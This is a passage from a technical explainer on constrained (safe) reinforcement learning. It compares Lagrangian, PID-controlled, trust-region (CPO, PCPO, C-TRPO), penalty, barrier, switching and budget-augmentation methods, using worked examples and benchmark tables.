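F(s) is the predicted future cost from state s, and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. The network then learns these targets by ordinary regression, in five small steps after every 200 policy updates. While violations remain large, ρ grows by 1% at a time, to a maximum of 5.

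This penalty also applies when the cost is slightly below the limit, unlike PPO-EAL's. In the two-action example, it makes p = 0.4 the single best policy when λ = 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues added the method to SAC and tested it on eight tasks, with five runs of four million steps each. It had the best overall balance of return and cost, and its oscillations were much smaller than those of the ordinary multiplier network. The oscillations grew when they kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent instead of regression, so the regression contributes to the improvement. The trained network also produced higher multipliers around obstacles as the robot moved faster, which is sensible because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

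The multipliers provably converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem if return is concave and cost convex in the policy, each policy update finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent any multiplier function. Deep reinforcement learning meets none of these conditions in general. The comparison also comes from the method's own developers.

### Last-iterate convergence

A method has last-iterate convergence if the current policy and λ approach a solution as training continues. This guarantee is stronger than the classical one, which applies to averages over the course of training. Theorists have obtained it mainly with optimistic and regularised updates.

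An optimistic update assumes that the latest change in the gradient will continue, so it replaces the current gradient with twice the current one minus the previous one. For λ, this gives

λ ← λ + η(2Δ_now − Δ_previous) = λ + ηΔ_now + η(Δ_now − Δ_previous)

which is PI control (PID without the derivative term) with equal proportional and integral gains. In the two-action example, equal gains on λ alone are not enough to shrink the spiral. But the policy makes an optimistic update as well, and together they shrink the swings by about 27% per turn, the same as K_P = 0.02 with the plain policy update.

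In a regularised update, the simplest extra term for λ is a pull towards zero:

λ ← λ + η(Δ − τλ)

In the example, with η = 0.01 and τ = 2, the swings again shrink by 27% per turn. But λ now settles where Δ = τλ, so the cost return ends at 4.4 instead of 4. A smaller τ reduces this error but requires smaller steps for stability, so training takes longer.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues analysed both kinds of update in a 2023 paper. With regularisation, the final policy approaches an optimal one at a sublinear rate, meaning that each further gain in accuracy takes more steps than the last. On small problems with exact gradients, the optimistic version converges at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step.

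Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) also used optimistic updates in *ReLOAD* and proved last-iterate convergence. They then tested the method with neural networks on continuous control tasks, where the proof does not apply.

Earlier bounds for primal-dual methods let a safe episode cancel an unsafe one. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved that a regularised method can keep the total violation during learning growing more slowly than the number of episodes without such cancellation. Their agent learns a model of an environment whose states can be listed in a table. None of these results guarantees convergence for PPO with a deep network, but they give a reason to expect damping from the proportional term, since optimism adds the same correction.

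### Tuning a controller

A designer can add the terms one at a time:

1. Check that the limit is achievable by training an agent on cost alone, and measure the standard error of the average cost per batch.
2. Start with the plain update. Choose K_I so that λ can reach a useful value in a tolerable number of batches. If λ should reach about 1 within 50 batches and the typical excess is 15, K_I should be about 1 / (15 × 50) ≈ 0.0013.
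3. If the cost oscillates, set K_P to about ten times K_I and raise it until the oscillation is no larger than the noise. Multiply K_P by the standard error to see how much noise it passes on to λ. With K_P = 0.05 and a standard error of 7, this is 0.35, or about 0.06 with 95% smoothing.
4. Add the derivative term only if the cost still overshoots when it first reaches the limit.
5. Repeat the chosen setting with several seeds and a second limit, and compare both the return and the total violation.

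For PPO-EAL, Ding and colleagues similarly recommend tuning the learning rates first and then adding momentum without changing those rates.

One objection to all these controllers is that they replace one sensitive setting with several. The plain update has one learning rate, while the PID version has three gains, two smoothing factors and a delay for the derivative term. ADRC sets one gain automatically, but the designer still has to choose two others and the rate of descent. ALaM adds a cap on its penalty, a growth factor and a schedule for training the network.

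Extra settings don't necessarily require more tuning if each one works over a wide range. The thousandfold range of K_I on DoggoGoal2 supports this for the proportional term, but the range is limited: with one choice of gains, Spoor and colleagues' runs on the Goal task never reached the limit. The proportional term is the strongest candidate for a default because it adds only one gain and a smoothing factor, and both PPO-EAL and ADRC rely on some form of it.

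## Constraining each policy update: CPO and its successors

Adjusting a multiplier λ changes only how heavily cost is penalised, so the policy can break the limit many times before λ reaches the right value. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method that tries to meet the limit at every update. CPO builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the forerunner of PPO. TRPO looks for the update that raises reward most while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a bound δ. CPO adds the condition that the new policy's predicted cost must be within the limit.

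### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The program has data only from the current policy π, but it has to judge a candidate π′ that it has never run. An exact identity relates their cost returns:

J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + average of A_c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here A_c is the cost advantage under π, and the average is over the states that π′ would visit and the actions it would take there. CPO can compute the actions but not the states, so it uses the states that π visited instead. This estimate is called a surrogate, and CPO predicts the reward in the same way.

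In the two-action example the surrogate is exact, because each episode has only one decision, so the policy cannot change which states come later. At p = 0.3 the average cost is 3, so the cost advantages are +7 for the risky action and −3 for the safe one. Raising p to 0.4 gives a predicted change of 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1, which matches the true rise in average cost from 3 to 4. In longer tasks the prediction is accurate only for small updates.

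### Solving for the step

A neural network has too many weights for the program to solve this problem exactly, so CPO approximates it. Let x be the change in the weights, g and b the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and c = J_c − d the current excess over the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights move. The problem is then:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

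Its solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ

where λ is the multiplier for cost and κ is the one for the trust region. With a single cost there is a formula for both. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the cost condition restricts the step,

κ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + κc) / s

Otherwise λ is zero and the step is the same as TRPO's.

Suppose a policy has two weights. Raising either of them raises the reward at a rate of 1, but raising the first also raises the cost at a rate of 10. If H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.01, the step can be at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141 long:

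| Cost before the update | First weight | Second weight | λ | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | +0.100 | +0.100 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 below | +0.050 | +0.132 | 0.062 | +0.5 | +0.18 |
| At the limit | 0 | +0.141 | 0.100 | 0 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 above | −0.050 | +0.132 | 0.138 | −0.5 | +0.08 |
| 2 above | −0.141 | 0 | none | −1.4 | −0.14 |

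In the last row, no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, because none lowers the cost by more than 1.4. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.

CPO computes λ from scratch at each update, so it avoids the overshoot that occurs in PPO-Lagrangian, where λ accumulates past violations. CPO also avoids the problem of tied policies, because it enforces the limit directly and doesn't rely on a value of λ at which all policies are equally good. In the two-action example with exact estimates, it raises p to 0.4, where the cost reaches 4, and stops.

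Inverting H takes too much computation for a large network, so the program approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, which requires only products of H with a vector. It then runs a backtracking line search. It tests the proposed step on the batch, and if the surrogate cost or the KL divergence is too high, it shortens the step and tests again.

### A guarantee with no force at ordinary settings

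Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost after one update, assuming that the program solves the surrogate problem exactly:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a return adds up costs over roughly that many steps. The other appears because changing the agent's behaviour at one step also changes which states it visits afterwards.

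With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound allows a violation of

0.1414 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400

But if the cost is 0 or 1 at each step, its discounted sum can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which gives a bound of about 5,600 when the discounted sum can be at most 200. At γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 200 times smaller to bring the bound down to 100, and about two million times smaller to guarantee a violation of at most 1.

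A small update can still produce a large ε, because ε is a maximum over all states and the trust region limits only the average change. Such an update changes the expected cost advantage only slightly in most states, so ε = 1 may be too pessimistic. But even with ε = 0.01, the bound allows a violation of 14. The benchmark's limit of 25 per episode corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5, so the new policy could still have more than six times the permitted cost.

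The same theory also yields an update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. This update adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, and the margin grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Achiam and colleagues thought the resulting steps were too small for practical use when γ is close to 1, so they replaced the margin with the trust region. The evidence that CPO keeps its policies near the limit therefore has to come from experiments.

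### How CPO did in its first tests

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay within a narrower safe region. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. A simple point robot and a four-legged one did both tasks, and a humanoid did only Circle. The comparison method adjusted λ during training and took the same kind of trust-region step as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set λ.

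CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point robot. With the adjusted multiplier, the cost usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. For the four-legged robot on Circle, the cost was near the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The λ needed to restrain it then rose faster than the updates could increase λ. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point robot safe but greatly reduced its reward.

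A fixed penalty weight was also hard to choose. On the same Circle task, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward.

These results have two qualifications. The point robot's episodes lasted at most 65 steps on Circle and 15 on Gather, so small errors had little time to add up. In every combination of robot and task except the point robot on Gather, the agent trained on the real cost plus a small network's prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. This addition raises the cost before the agent enters an unsafe state, which builds in a margin of safety. Without it, CPO came close to meeting the limit but did somewhat worse.

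### Why CPO misses limits in practice

CPO approximates the cost as a linear function of the weights. In the earlier example, where five actions each become 1.2 times as likely, a linear estimate is that the whole sequence becomes twice as likely, but the true factor is about 2.5. The surrogate has a related error because it doesn't account for the new policy visiting different states.

The program also estimates H from a limited sample and inverts it only approximately. Errors in H affect both λ and the step direction because q, r and s all contain H⁻¹. The line search cannot detect all of these errors because it tests the step on the same batch used to compute it.

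The cost critic is another source of error. With the two larger robots, Achiam and colleagues found that a standard way of estimating cost advantages greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, which led to unsafe steps. In the example with two weights, suppose the policy is 0.5 over the limit and the first weight is estimated to change the cost at a rate of 20, when the true rate is 10. The program lowers the weight by 0.025 to remove the whole violation, but removes only half of it. Achiam and colleagues fixed the problem by reducing the influence of the measured costs of later steps, which makes the estimate rely more on the critic.

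Finally, CPO relies on a noisy estimate of the current cost. In the earlier example with 30 episodes per batch, the average cost had a standard error of about 7, and an error of this size moved an adjusted λ by only 0.07. CPO, however, uses the estimate without allowing for error and, once the constraint affects the step, chooses an update whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit. If the estimate is too low as often as it is too high, about half of the resulting policies will exceed the limit.

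Another cause, according to Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) in *Embedding Safety into RL*, is that the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the first row of the table, λ is zero and the policy moves towards higher cost as fast as the trust region allows. They attribute CPO's oscillation around the limit and its large overshoots to this late response combined with noisy cost advantages.

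Errors in units also matter more in CPO than in PPO-Lagrangian. CPO adds the current excess c to a predicted change in discounted cost, so c has to be discounted too. If a program uses an undiscounted excess of 15 where the discounted one is 1.5, it will require a cost reduction ten times too large and may take recovery steps when an ordinary update would be enough.

### PCPO: improve first, then project

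*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. PCPO first takes a TRPO step for reward alone, then projects the result back to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised cost condition. The projection can measure distance either as ordinary distance between weights or as KL divergence.

With the two weights above and a cost 0.5 below the limit, the reward step increases each weight by 0.1. PCPO's projection then reduces the first weight's increase to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.1. The predicted gain in reward is 0.15 for PCPO and 0.18 for CPO, because CPO uses the room left in the trust region to raise the second weight further.

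The two methods differ more when the cost is far over the limit. If the excess is 2, PCPO's update lowers the first weight by 0.2, which removes the whole predicted violation in one update, and still raises the second weight by 0.1. PCPO therefore needs no separate recovery rule. But the update's KL divergence is 0.025, two and a half times what the trust region allows, so the linear prediction behind it is less reliable. For the same reason, PCPO's bound on violation grows with the current violation when the policy is over the limit. If the current policy meets the limit, the bound is the same as CPO's.

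Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. They report 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. A later benchmark, the OmniSafe library's results page *On-Policy Algorithms*, did not reproduce the gain in reward. It covers 14 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and training runs of 10 million steps, and PCPO earned less reward than CPO on 13 of them. On a running task with a four-legged robot, for example, PCPO earned 2,257 and CPO earned 3,099, and both stayed within the cost limit.

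### FOCOPS and CUP: avoiding the matrix

CPO and PCPO both have to work with H, which takes more computation and more complicated code than PPO's ordinary gradient steps. FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space), which Zhang, Vuong and Ross introduced in 2020, avoids this by working with action probabilities first and weights second. If the policy could assign any probabilities it liked, the best update in each state would be

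new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (A_r − λA_c) / κ )

The program trains the network towards these probabilities with ordinary gradient steps, leaving out states where the policy has already moved too far.

In the two-action example at p = 0.4, the risky action has a reward advantage of 1.2 and a cost advantage of 6. With κ = 5, the target for p is 0.45 if λ = 0.1, 0.40 if λ = 0.2, and 0.35 if λ = 0.3. The update therefore depends on having the right λ. FOCOPS adjusts λ much as PPO-Lagrangian does, raising it after a violation and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The designer sets κ in advance. FOCOPS is simpler than CPO, but it gives up CPO's most distinctive feature, solving for λ at each update.

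CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), keeps PCPO's two steps but performs both with ordinary gradients. It builds its surrogates on generalised advantage estimation, which most implementations already use. In practice, its projection minimises the sum of the KL divergence from the improved policy and λ times the predicted cost, where λ is again adjusted according to past violations.

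OmniSafe gives results for all four methods alongside versions with an adjusted multiplier. On the six running tasks, CPO, PCPO and CUP had average costs within the limit every time, and FOCOPS did so on five. The eight navigation tasks were much harder. Averaging the published figures over these eight gives:

| Method | How it handles cost | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
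| CPO | Solves for λ at each update | 7.8 | 40.1 | 0 |
| PCPO | Projects onto the constraint | 5.9 | 42.8 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Adjusts λ | 5.5 | 33.7 | 1 |
| CUP | Projects, adjusts λ | 4.1 | 78.6 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts λ | 4.6 | 32.6 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts λ | 8.0 | 28.7 | 2 |
| TRPO with PID control | Controls λ | 6.5 | 24.0 | 4 |

The most informative comparison is between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, because both take trust-region steps and differ mainly in how they set λ. TRPO-Lagrangian earned about the same reward and exceeded the limit by 4 on average, compared with 15 for CPO. Achiam and colleagues found the opposite. The longer navigation episodes and the absence of their added safety cost may both contribute to the discrepancy. Results varied widely between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. On PointGoal2, CUP's cost was 107 with a standard deviation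 of 204.

### C-TRPO: a trust region inside the limit

CPO has one boundary for the KL divergence and another for the cost, and it ignores the second until a step would cross it. Milosevic and colleagues combine the two. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the size of an update by

D = KL divergence + β × barrier term

and requires D ≤ δ. The barrier term depends on the remaining margin m, the amount by which the current cost is below the limit. As m shrinks, the same increase in cost counts as a larger step, so the trust region becomes narrower in the direction of higher cost. Changes that leave the cost the same are unaffected. As β approaches zero, the method approaches CPO.

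The practical step uses TRPO's formula with H replaced by

H + (β/m) bbᵀ

where Milosevic and colleagues multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that they are averages per step. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, C-TRPO compares with CPO as follows in the example with two weights, before any line search:

| Cost before the update | Change in cost, CPO | Change in cost, C-TRPO | Change in reward, CPO | Change in reward, C-TRPO |
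|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | +1.0 | +0.73 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| 0.5 below | +0.5 | +0.41 | +0.18 | +0.16 |

C-TRPO starts slowing the rise in cost farther from the cost limit than CPO does, giving up a little reward at each step. Its barrier changes the size of the steps but not the objective, so the optimal policy stays the same. A fixed barrier penalty in the objective would change the optimal policy.

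If the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO lowers the cost without regard to reward, as CPO's recovery step does. But it resumes training for reward only when the cost is well below the limit. In the experiments, the threshold was 80% of the limit, so a limit of 25 meant reducing the cost to 20. This rule, called hysteresis, keeps the policy from getting stuck at the limit and switching back and forth between lowering cost and training for reward.

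Milosevic and colleagues proved that, with infinitely small steps and exact estimates, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it and the return converges to the best feasible one. The proof also assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. The bound for a single practical update has the same form as CPO's, with δ replaced by a smaller number, but this does not make the bound tight enough to be useful. Halving δ would lower the figure of 1,400 only to about 990.

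The barrier term is also weaker in practice. In theory, it becomes infinite as the new policy approaches the limit. The version used in the experiments is based on the function x log x, takes the old and new policies in the opposite order, and rises only to m at the limit. With a margin of 0.005 per step and β = 1, it adds at most 0.005 to D, half of a trust region of size 0.01. The program still rejects policies whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, as CPO does, but the prediction can be wrong.

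Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four navigation and four running tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps for each. Like Stooke and colleagues, they measured safety during training by the total violation over all iterations. C-TRPO's final policies were within the limit on average, unlike those of CPO and CUP, and its reward was competitive with the best methods. Its total violation was clearly lower than that of the other high-reward methods and similar to PCPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian also ended within the limit, but with much more violation during training. P3O, a penalty method, had the least violation, but its reward was lower.

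Hysteresis alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a separate test, it reduced violations for both CPO and C-TRPO, but C-TRPO without hysteresis still had less total violation than CPO with it. When Milosevic and colleagues added random errors to the cost critic's predictions on one running task, violations increased with the size of the errors. The new trust region therefore reduces CPO's sensitivity to the hard boundary at the cost limit but still depends on a good estimate of cost.

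*CSPO* (2026), which proposes another constrained training method, describes C-TRPO's updates near the limit as conservative but stable. SB-TRPO, the 2025 method for limits of zero, changes the recovery step instead. With a limit of zero, CPO would spend most of training in recovery and learn little about the task. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the rest of the trust region to improve reward.

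### When to choose this family

If the agent trains in a simulator and only the final policy matters, an adjusted multiplier is the better default. OmniSafe's results don't suggest that solving for λ at each update leads to safer final policies, and they favour PID control with a trust-region step. PPO-Lagrangian is also simpler to program and avoids the conjugate gradient calculations and line search that CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO need at every update.

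The case for constraining each update is stronger when violations during training have real consequences and the designer already has a policy that meets the limit. These methods don't have to wait for λ to adjust, so if the designer lowers the limit partway through training, the next update responds to it. Of these methods, C-TRPO has the best evidence for low violation during training at a competitive reward, although that evidence comes from its developers.

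A designer who takes this route should set the program's limit below the real one, because the theoretical guarantee offers no protection. If the real limit is 25 and the measured cost has a standard error of 7, an allowance of two standard errors puts the program's limit at 11. Halving the error would raise that limit to 18, but it requires four times as many episodes for each update. The allowance covers only noise in the measured cost, not errors in the predicted effect of the update, so a robot learning among people would still need a separate mechanism to stop it.

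## Penalties, barriers and other methods without a learned multiplier

CPO still has to solve for λ at every update. Other methods don't use λ. They keep the ordinary updates of PPO or a similar algorithm and enforce the limit through a fixed penalty, a barrier, a switching rule or a change to the environment.

### P3O: a fixed penalty on violations

P3O (penalised proximal policy optimisation) subtracts a penalty only when the cost return exceeds the limit:

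J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d)

The weight κ is fixed and, unlike λ, penalizes only cost above the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) calls this an exact penalty because a finite weight is enough to recover the solution of the constrained problem, unlike with a quadratic penalty. The paper's theorem requires κ to be at least as large as the optimal λ, or the largest optimal λ if there are several constraints.

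In the two-action example, the slope of this objective in p is 2 below the limit and 2 − 10κ above it. The objective therefore decreases above the limit only if κ exceeds 0.2, the optimal λ. The theorem, which *CSPO* repeats, also allows κ to equal λ. But at κ = 0.2, every policy from p = 0.4 to p = 1 scores 1.8, so maximizing the objective can still produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

Plain gradient steps of size 0.01 eventually settle into these patterns:

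| Weight κ | Cost return | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays at 10 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | Between 4.0 and 4.2 | 1.82 |
| 1 | Between 3.4 and 4.2 | 1.76 |
| 20 | Between 0 and 4.2 | 1.42 |

With a weight of 20, the best policy is still p = 0.4, but training cannot keep p there. One step after crossing the limit, p falls from 0.42 to 0, then takes 21 steps to climb back. PPO's clipping would reduce this drop by removing the incentive to go below about 0.34.

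A large weight also magnifies prediction errors. Like CPO, P3O predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1 + κ for a single constraint, so it is about 16 times as large at κ = 20 as at κ = 0.3.

The practical version maximises

clipped reward objective − κ max(0, clipped cost change + (1 − γ)(J_c − d))

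The clipped cost change is the average of max(ρÂ_c, clip(ρ)Â_c), where ρ is the probability ratio. The last term is the current excess over the limit, scaled to a single step. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian's policy objective, this objective compares the cost with the limit, so if the policy starts an update within the limit and its predicted cost then crosses it, the penalty takes effect during that update.

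Since the optimal λ is unknown, Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ gradually up to a cap or normalising the advantages and keeping κ fixed. They used a fixed κ of 20. Normalising changes the threshold that κ must exceed. In the two-action example, the cost advantages are five times as large as the reward advantages, so normalising raises the threshold from 0.2 to 1.

They compared P3O with three other methods, using five runs each:

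| Method | Ant Circle: reward | Ant Circle: cost (limit 50) | Point Gather: reward | Point Gather: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Ant Circle was little more than half the limit, so P3O's lead there may partly reflect how well PPO-Lagrangian's λ was tuned. "Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" reports that P3O worked over a wide range of penalty weights.

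Independent results for P3O are less favourable. In the OmniSafe benchmark, it met the cost limit of 25 on four of the six running tasks and on none of the eight navigation tasks. On the navigation tasks, its reward averaged about −0.1 and its cost averaged 50. The costs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 196 on PointGoal2. Robots that stop moving while inside a hazard would produce both the low reward and the occasional very high cost. In Milosevic and colleagues' tests, P3O's reward was also low, but so was its constraint violation.

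Zhang and colleagues fixed the weight at 5 in a later comparison that used off-policy training and a separate constraint for each state. They acknowledge that the largest λ is hard to determine and may be infinite in very dangerous states, in which case no finite weight would be exact. They therefore added a second stage that adjusts each proposed action in up to 20 small steps to lower its predicted cost.

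### IPO: a barrier at the limit

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, penalises the policy before it reaches the limit. It adds a logarithmic barrier to PPO's clipped objective:

L_PPO + log(d − J_c) / t

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost return approaches d. A larger t makes the barrier flatter inside the feasible region and steeper at its edge. The program adds one such term for each constraint.

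The barrier's gradient weights cost by 1 / (t(d − J_c)), so for a fixed t, the remaining margin d − J_c determines the multiplier. In the two-action example with t = 20, the policy settles at a cost of 3.75. The margin is 0.25, which makes the weight 1 / (20 × 0.25) = 0.2, the optimal λ. The reward is 1.75, compared with 1.80 at the cost limit. Raising t to 50 moves the cost to 3.9 and the reward to 1.78.

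The barrier therefore biases the policy towards caution. Liu and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most m/t for m constraints, and in this example it is exactly 1/t. Their proof assumes that a policy with zero gradient is optimal for the corresponding Lagrangian, which is true of convex problems but not generally of neural networks. The bound also applies to PPO's clipped objective, not the actual return.

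IPO needs a starting policy that meets the limit, because the logarithm of a negative margin is undefined. Liu and colleagues' Point Gather task doesn't satisfy this condition, because a random policy collects about 0.8 bombs per episode and the main limit was 0.1. Liu and colleagues don't explain how the barrier handles this start. A designer can avoid this problem by first training only to reduce cost, as CPO does in its recovery steps.

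Noise in the measured cost causes similar trouble later in training. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost return is 20 and the measured average has a standard error of 7. In about a quarter of batches, the measured cost will be above 25, where the barrier is undefined. If the measured cost is 24.5, the margin appears to be 0.5 instead of 5, which makes the weight on cost ten times too large. The allowance of two standard errors suggested for CPO would keep the measured cost below the limit in about 98% of batches, but the policy would have to hold its true cost near 11. Liu and colleagues found that IPO tolerated moderate random noise in the robot's movements, but they did not test errors in the cost estimate.

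On three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, IPO reached higher reward and lower cost than CPO. A Lagrangian version of PPO did as well as IPO on one task, but its results varied more during training. When Liu and colleagues raised the Point Gather limit to 1, CPO's cost rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25 with nearly the same reward as unconstrained PPO. The barrier raises IPO's objective as cost falls further below the limit, even when the limit doesn't restrict the best policy.

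The setting t is fairly easy to tune because both reward and cost rise with it. A designer can start with a large value and use binary search to find the highest value that still meets the cost limit.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) connects barriers with exact penalties. It proves that, for updates that raise the cost, a barrier-based trust region is equivalent to limiting each update to a fixed fraction of the remaining margin below the cost limit. If the fraction is one half and the policy is 8 below the limit, successive updates can raise the predicted cost by 4, then 2, then 1. The policy approaches the limit from below, but the program still has to estimate the margin.

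### CRPO: switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), from Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, never combines reward and cost in one objective. At each iteration it estimates the cost return and applies a rule with a tolerance η:

- If J_c ≤ d + η, take one step to increase reward.
- Otherwise, take one step to reduce cost.

If the policy violates several constraints, the algorithm picks any one of them and takes a step to reduce its cost. Each step can use PPO, TRPO or another policy optimiser. The starting policy doesn't have to be feasible, and the agent can return to improving reward without waiting for a multiplier to fall.

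In the two-action example with η = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, a reward step raises p by 0.02 and a cost step lowers it by 0.10. The policy repeats a cycle of six updates, in which its cost return rises from 3.6 to 4.6 in increments of 0.2 and then drops back to 3.6. This rapid switching, which occurs when a rule has a sharp threshold, is called chattering. The cycle has one cost step for every five reward steps, a ratio of 0.2, which equals the optimal λ, so CRPO reproduces the right trade-off through the frequency of its cost steps.

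Unlike the oscillation of λ, this cycle does not grow, and smaller steps and a smaller tolerance make it narrower. But noise in the measured cost can trigger the wrong step. If the standard error is 7, a tolerance of 0.5 has little effect, and the choice of step is almost random near the threshold. Hysteresis, as in C-TRPO, would reduce this switching.

Xu and colleagues proved that after T iterations, both the lost reward and the violation are at most of order 1/√T. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from the iterations whose measured cost was at most d + η, not to the last policy. In the example, the five such policies have costs from 3.6 to 4.4 and average exactly 4.0, but two of them exceed the limit.

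The first version of the theorem covers problems whose states can be listed in a table and uses natural policy gradients, a close relative of TRPO. Halving the error takes four times as many iterations, and each iteration needs more steps to estimate the values accurately. A second version covers neural networks with one hidden layer and adds an error that shrinks as the network's width to the power −1/8, so halving this added error requires a network 256 times as wide. For the same kind of network, the best earlier bound on constraint violation for a primal-dual method shrank only as the number of iterations to the power −1/4.

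In tests on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at their limits. A primal-dual method with a tuned learning rate for λ met the limits by the end, but alternated between enforcing them too strictly and too loosely. Both methods used TRPO steps. The plots average ten runs, which can hide chattering. OmniSafe's benchmark includes neither IPO nor CRPO, so it doesn't compare either with PPO-Lagrangian on harder tasks.

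### Sauté RL and Simmer: showing the agent its budget

A limit can also become part of the environment. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, treat the limit as a budget for each episode and add the unspent share z to what the agent observes. In their experiments, z starts at 1 and changes after each step according to

z ← z − cost / d

While z is at least 0, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty of −n at every step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment.

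An agent that observes its remaining budget can act differently in the same place. A robot that reaches a hazard with most of its budget left can take a shortcut through it, while one with little left can go around. An ordinary policy cannot distinguish these cases unless something else in the observation indicates how much budget remains.

With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that has a finite expected return must stay within the budget in practically every episode. In the two-action example, the agent could never take the risky action, because one risky episode costs 10 and the budget is 4. Its expected return would be 1.0, instead of the 1.8 available under a limit on expected cost.

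A finite penalty only approximates this guarantee. With n = 200, an agent that exceeds the cost limit ten steps before the end of an episode loses about 2,000. If a manoeuvre causes this once in 1,000 attempts, the expected loss is only 2, so the agent gains by attempting it whenever it brings more than 2 in reward. Very large values of n can also fail. On a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but values of 10,000 and above increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

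Each policy was tested on 100 episodes. On a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC had no violations, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO all had some. A hundred episodes without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. On Safety Gym, a few episodes did exceed the budget.

On the double pendulum, removing z from the observation made the agent too cautious, so it incurred much lower cost but earned less reward. Including z also lets a designer change the budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets.

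Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. It can also waste experience. If an untrained robot incurs a cost of 1 on one step in ten, it uses up a budget of 25 after about 250 steps. Each of the remaining 750 steps in the episode then brings the same penalty whatever the robot does, so it has no incentive to avoid further cost.

Simmer, introduced in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts with a small budget and raises it towards the real one during training, whereas ADRC's moving target descends to the limit. Simmer starts low because smaller budgets usually produced smaller bursts of cost early in training. One version sets the budget with a PI controller, which raises it when the measured cost is well below a reference schedule and lowers it after an excess. Another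 uses Q-learning to choose between raising, keeping and lowering the budget. Both assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the schedule, including the smallest. If it can't, then early in training it learns mainly to avoid cost.

### Ending the episode when the budget is spent

Early termination stops the episode as soon as the total cost reaches the budget. The agent loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. If the cost is at most 1 per step and the budget is 25, the total cost of an episode can't exceed 25, even at the start of training.

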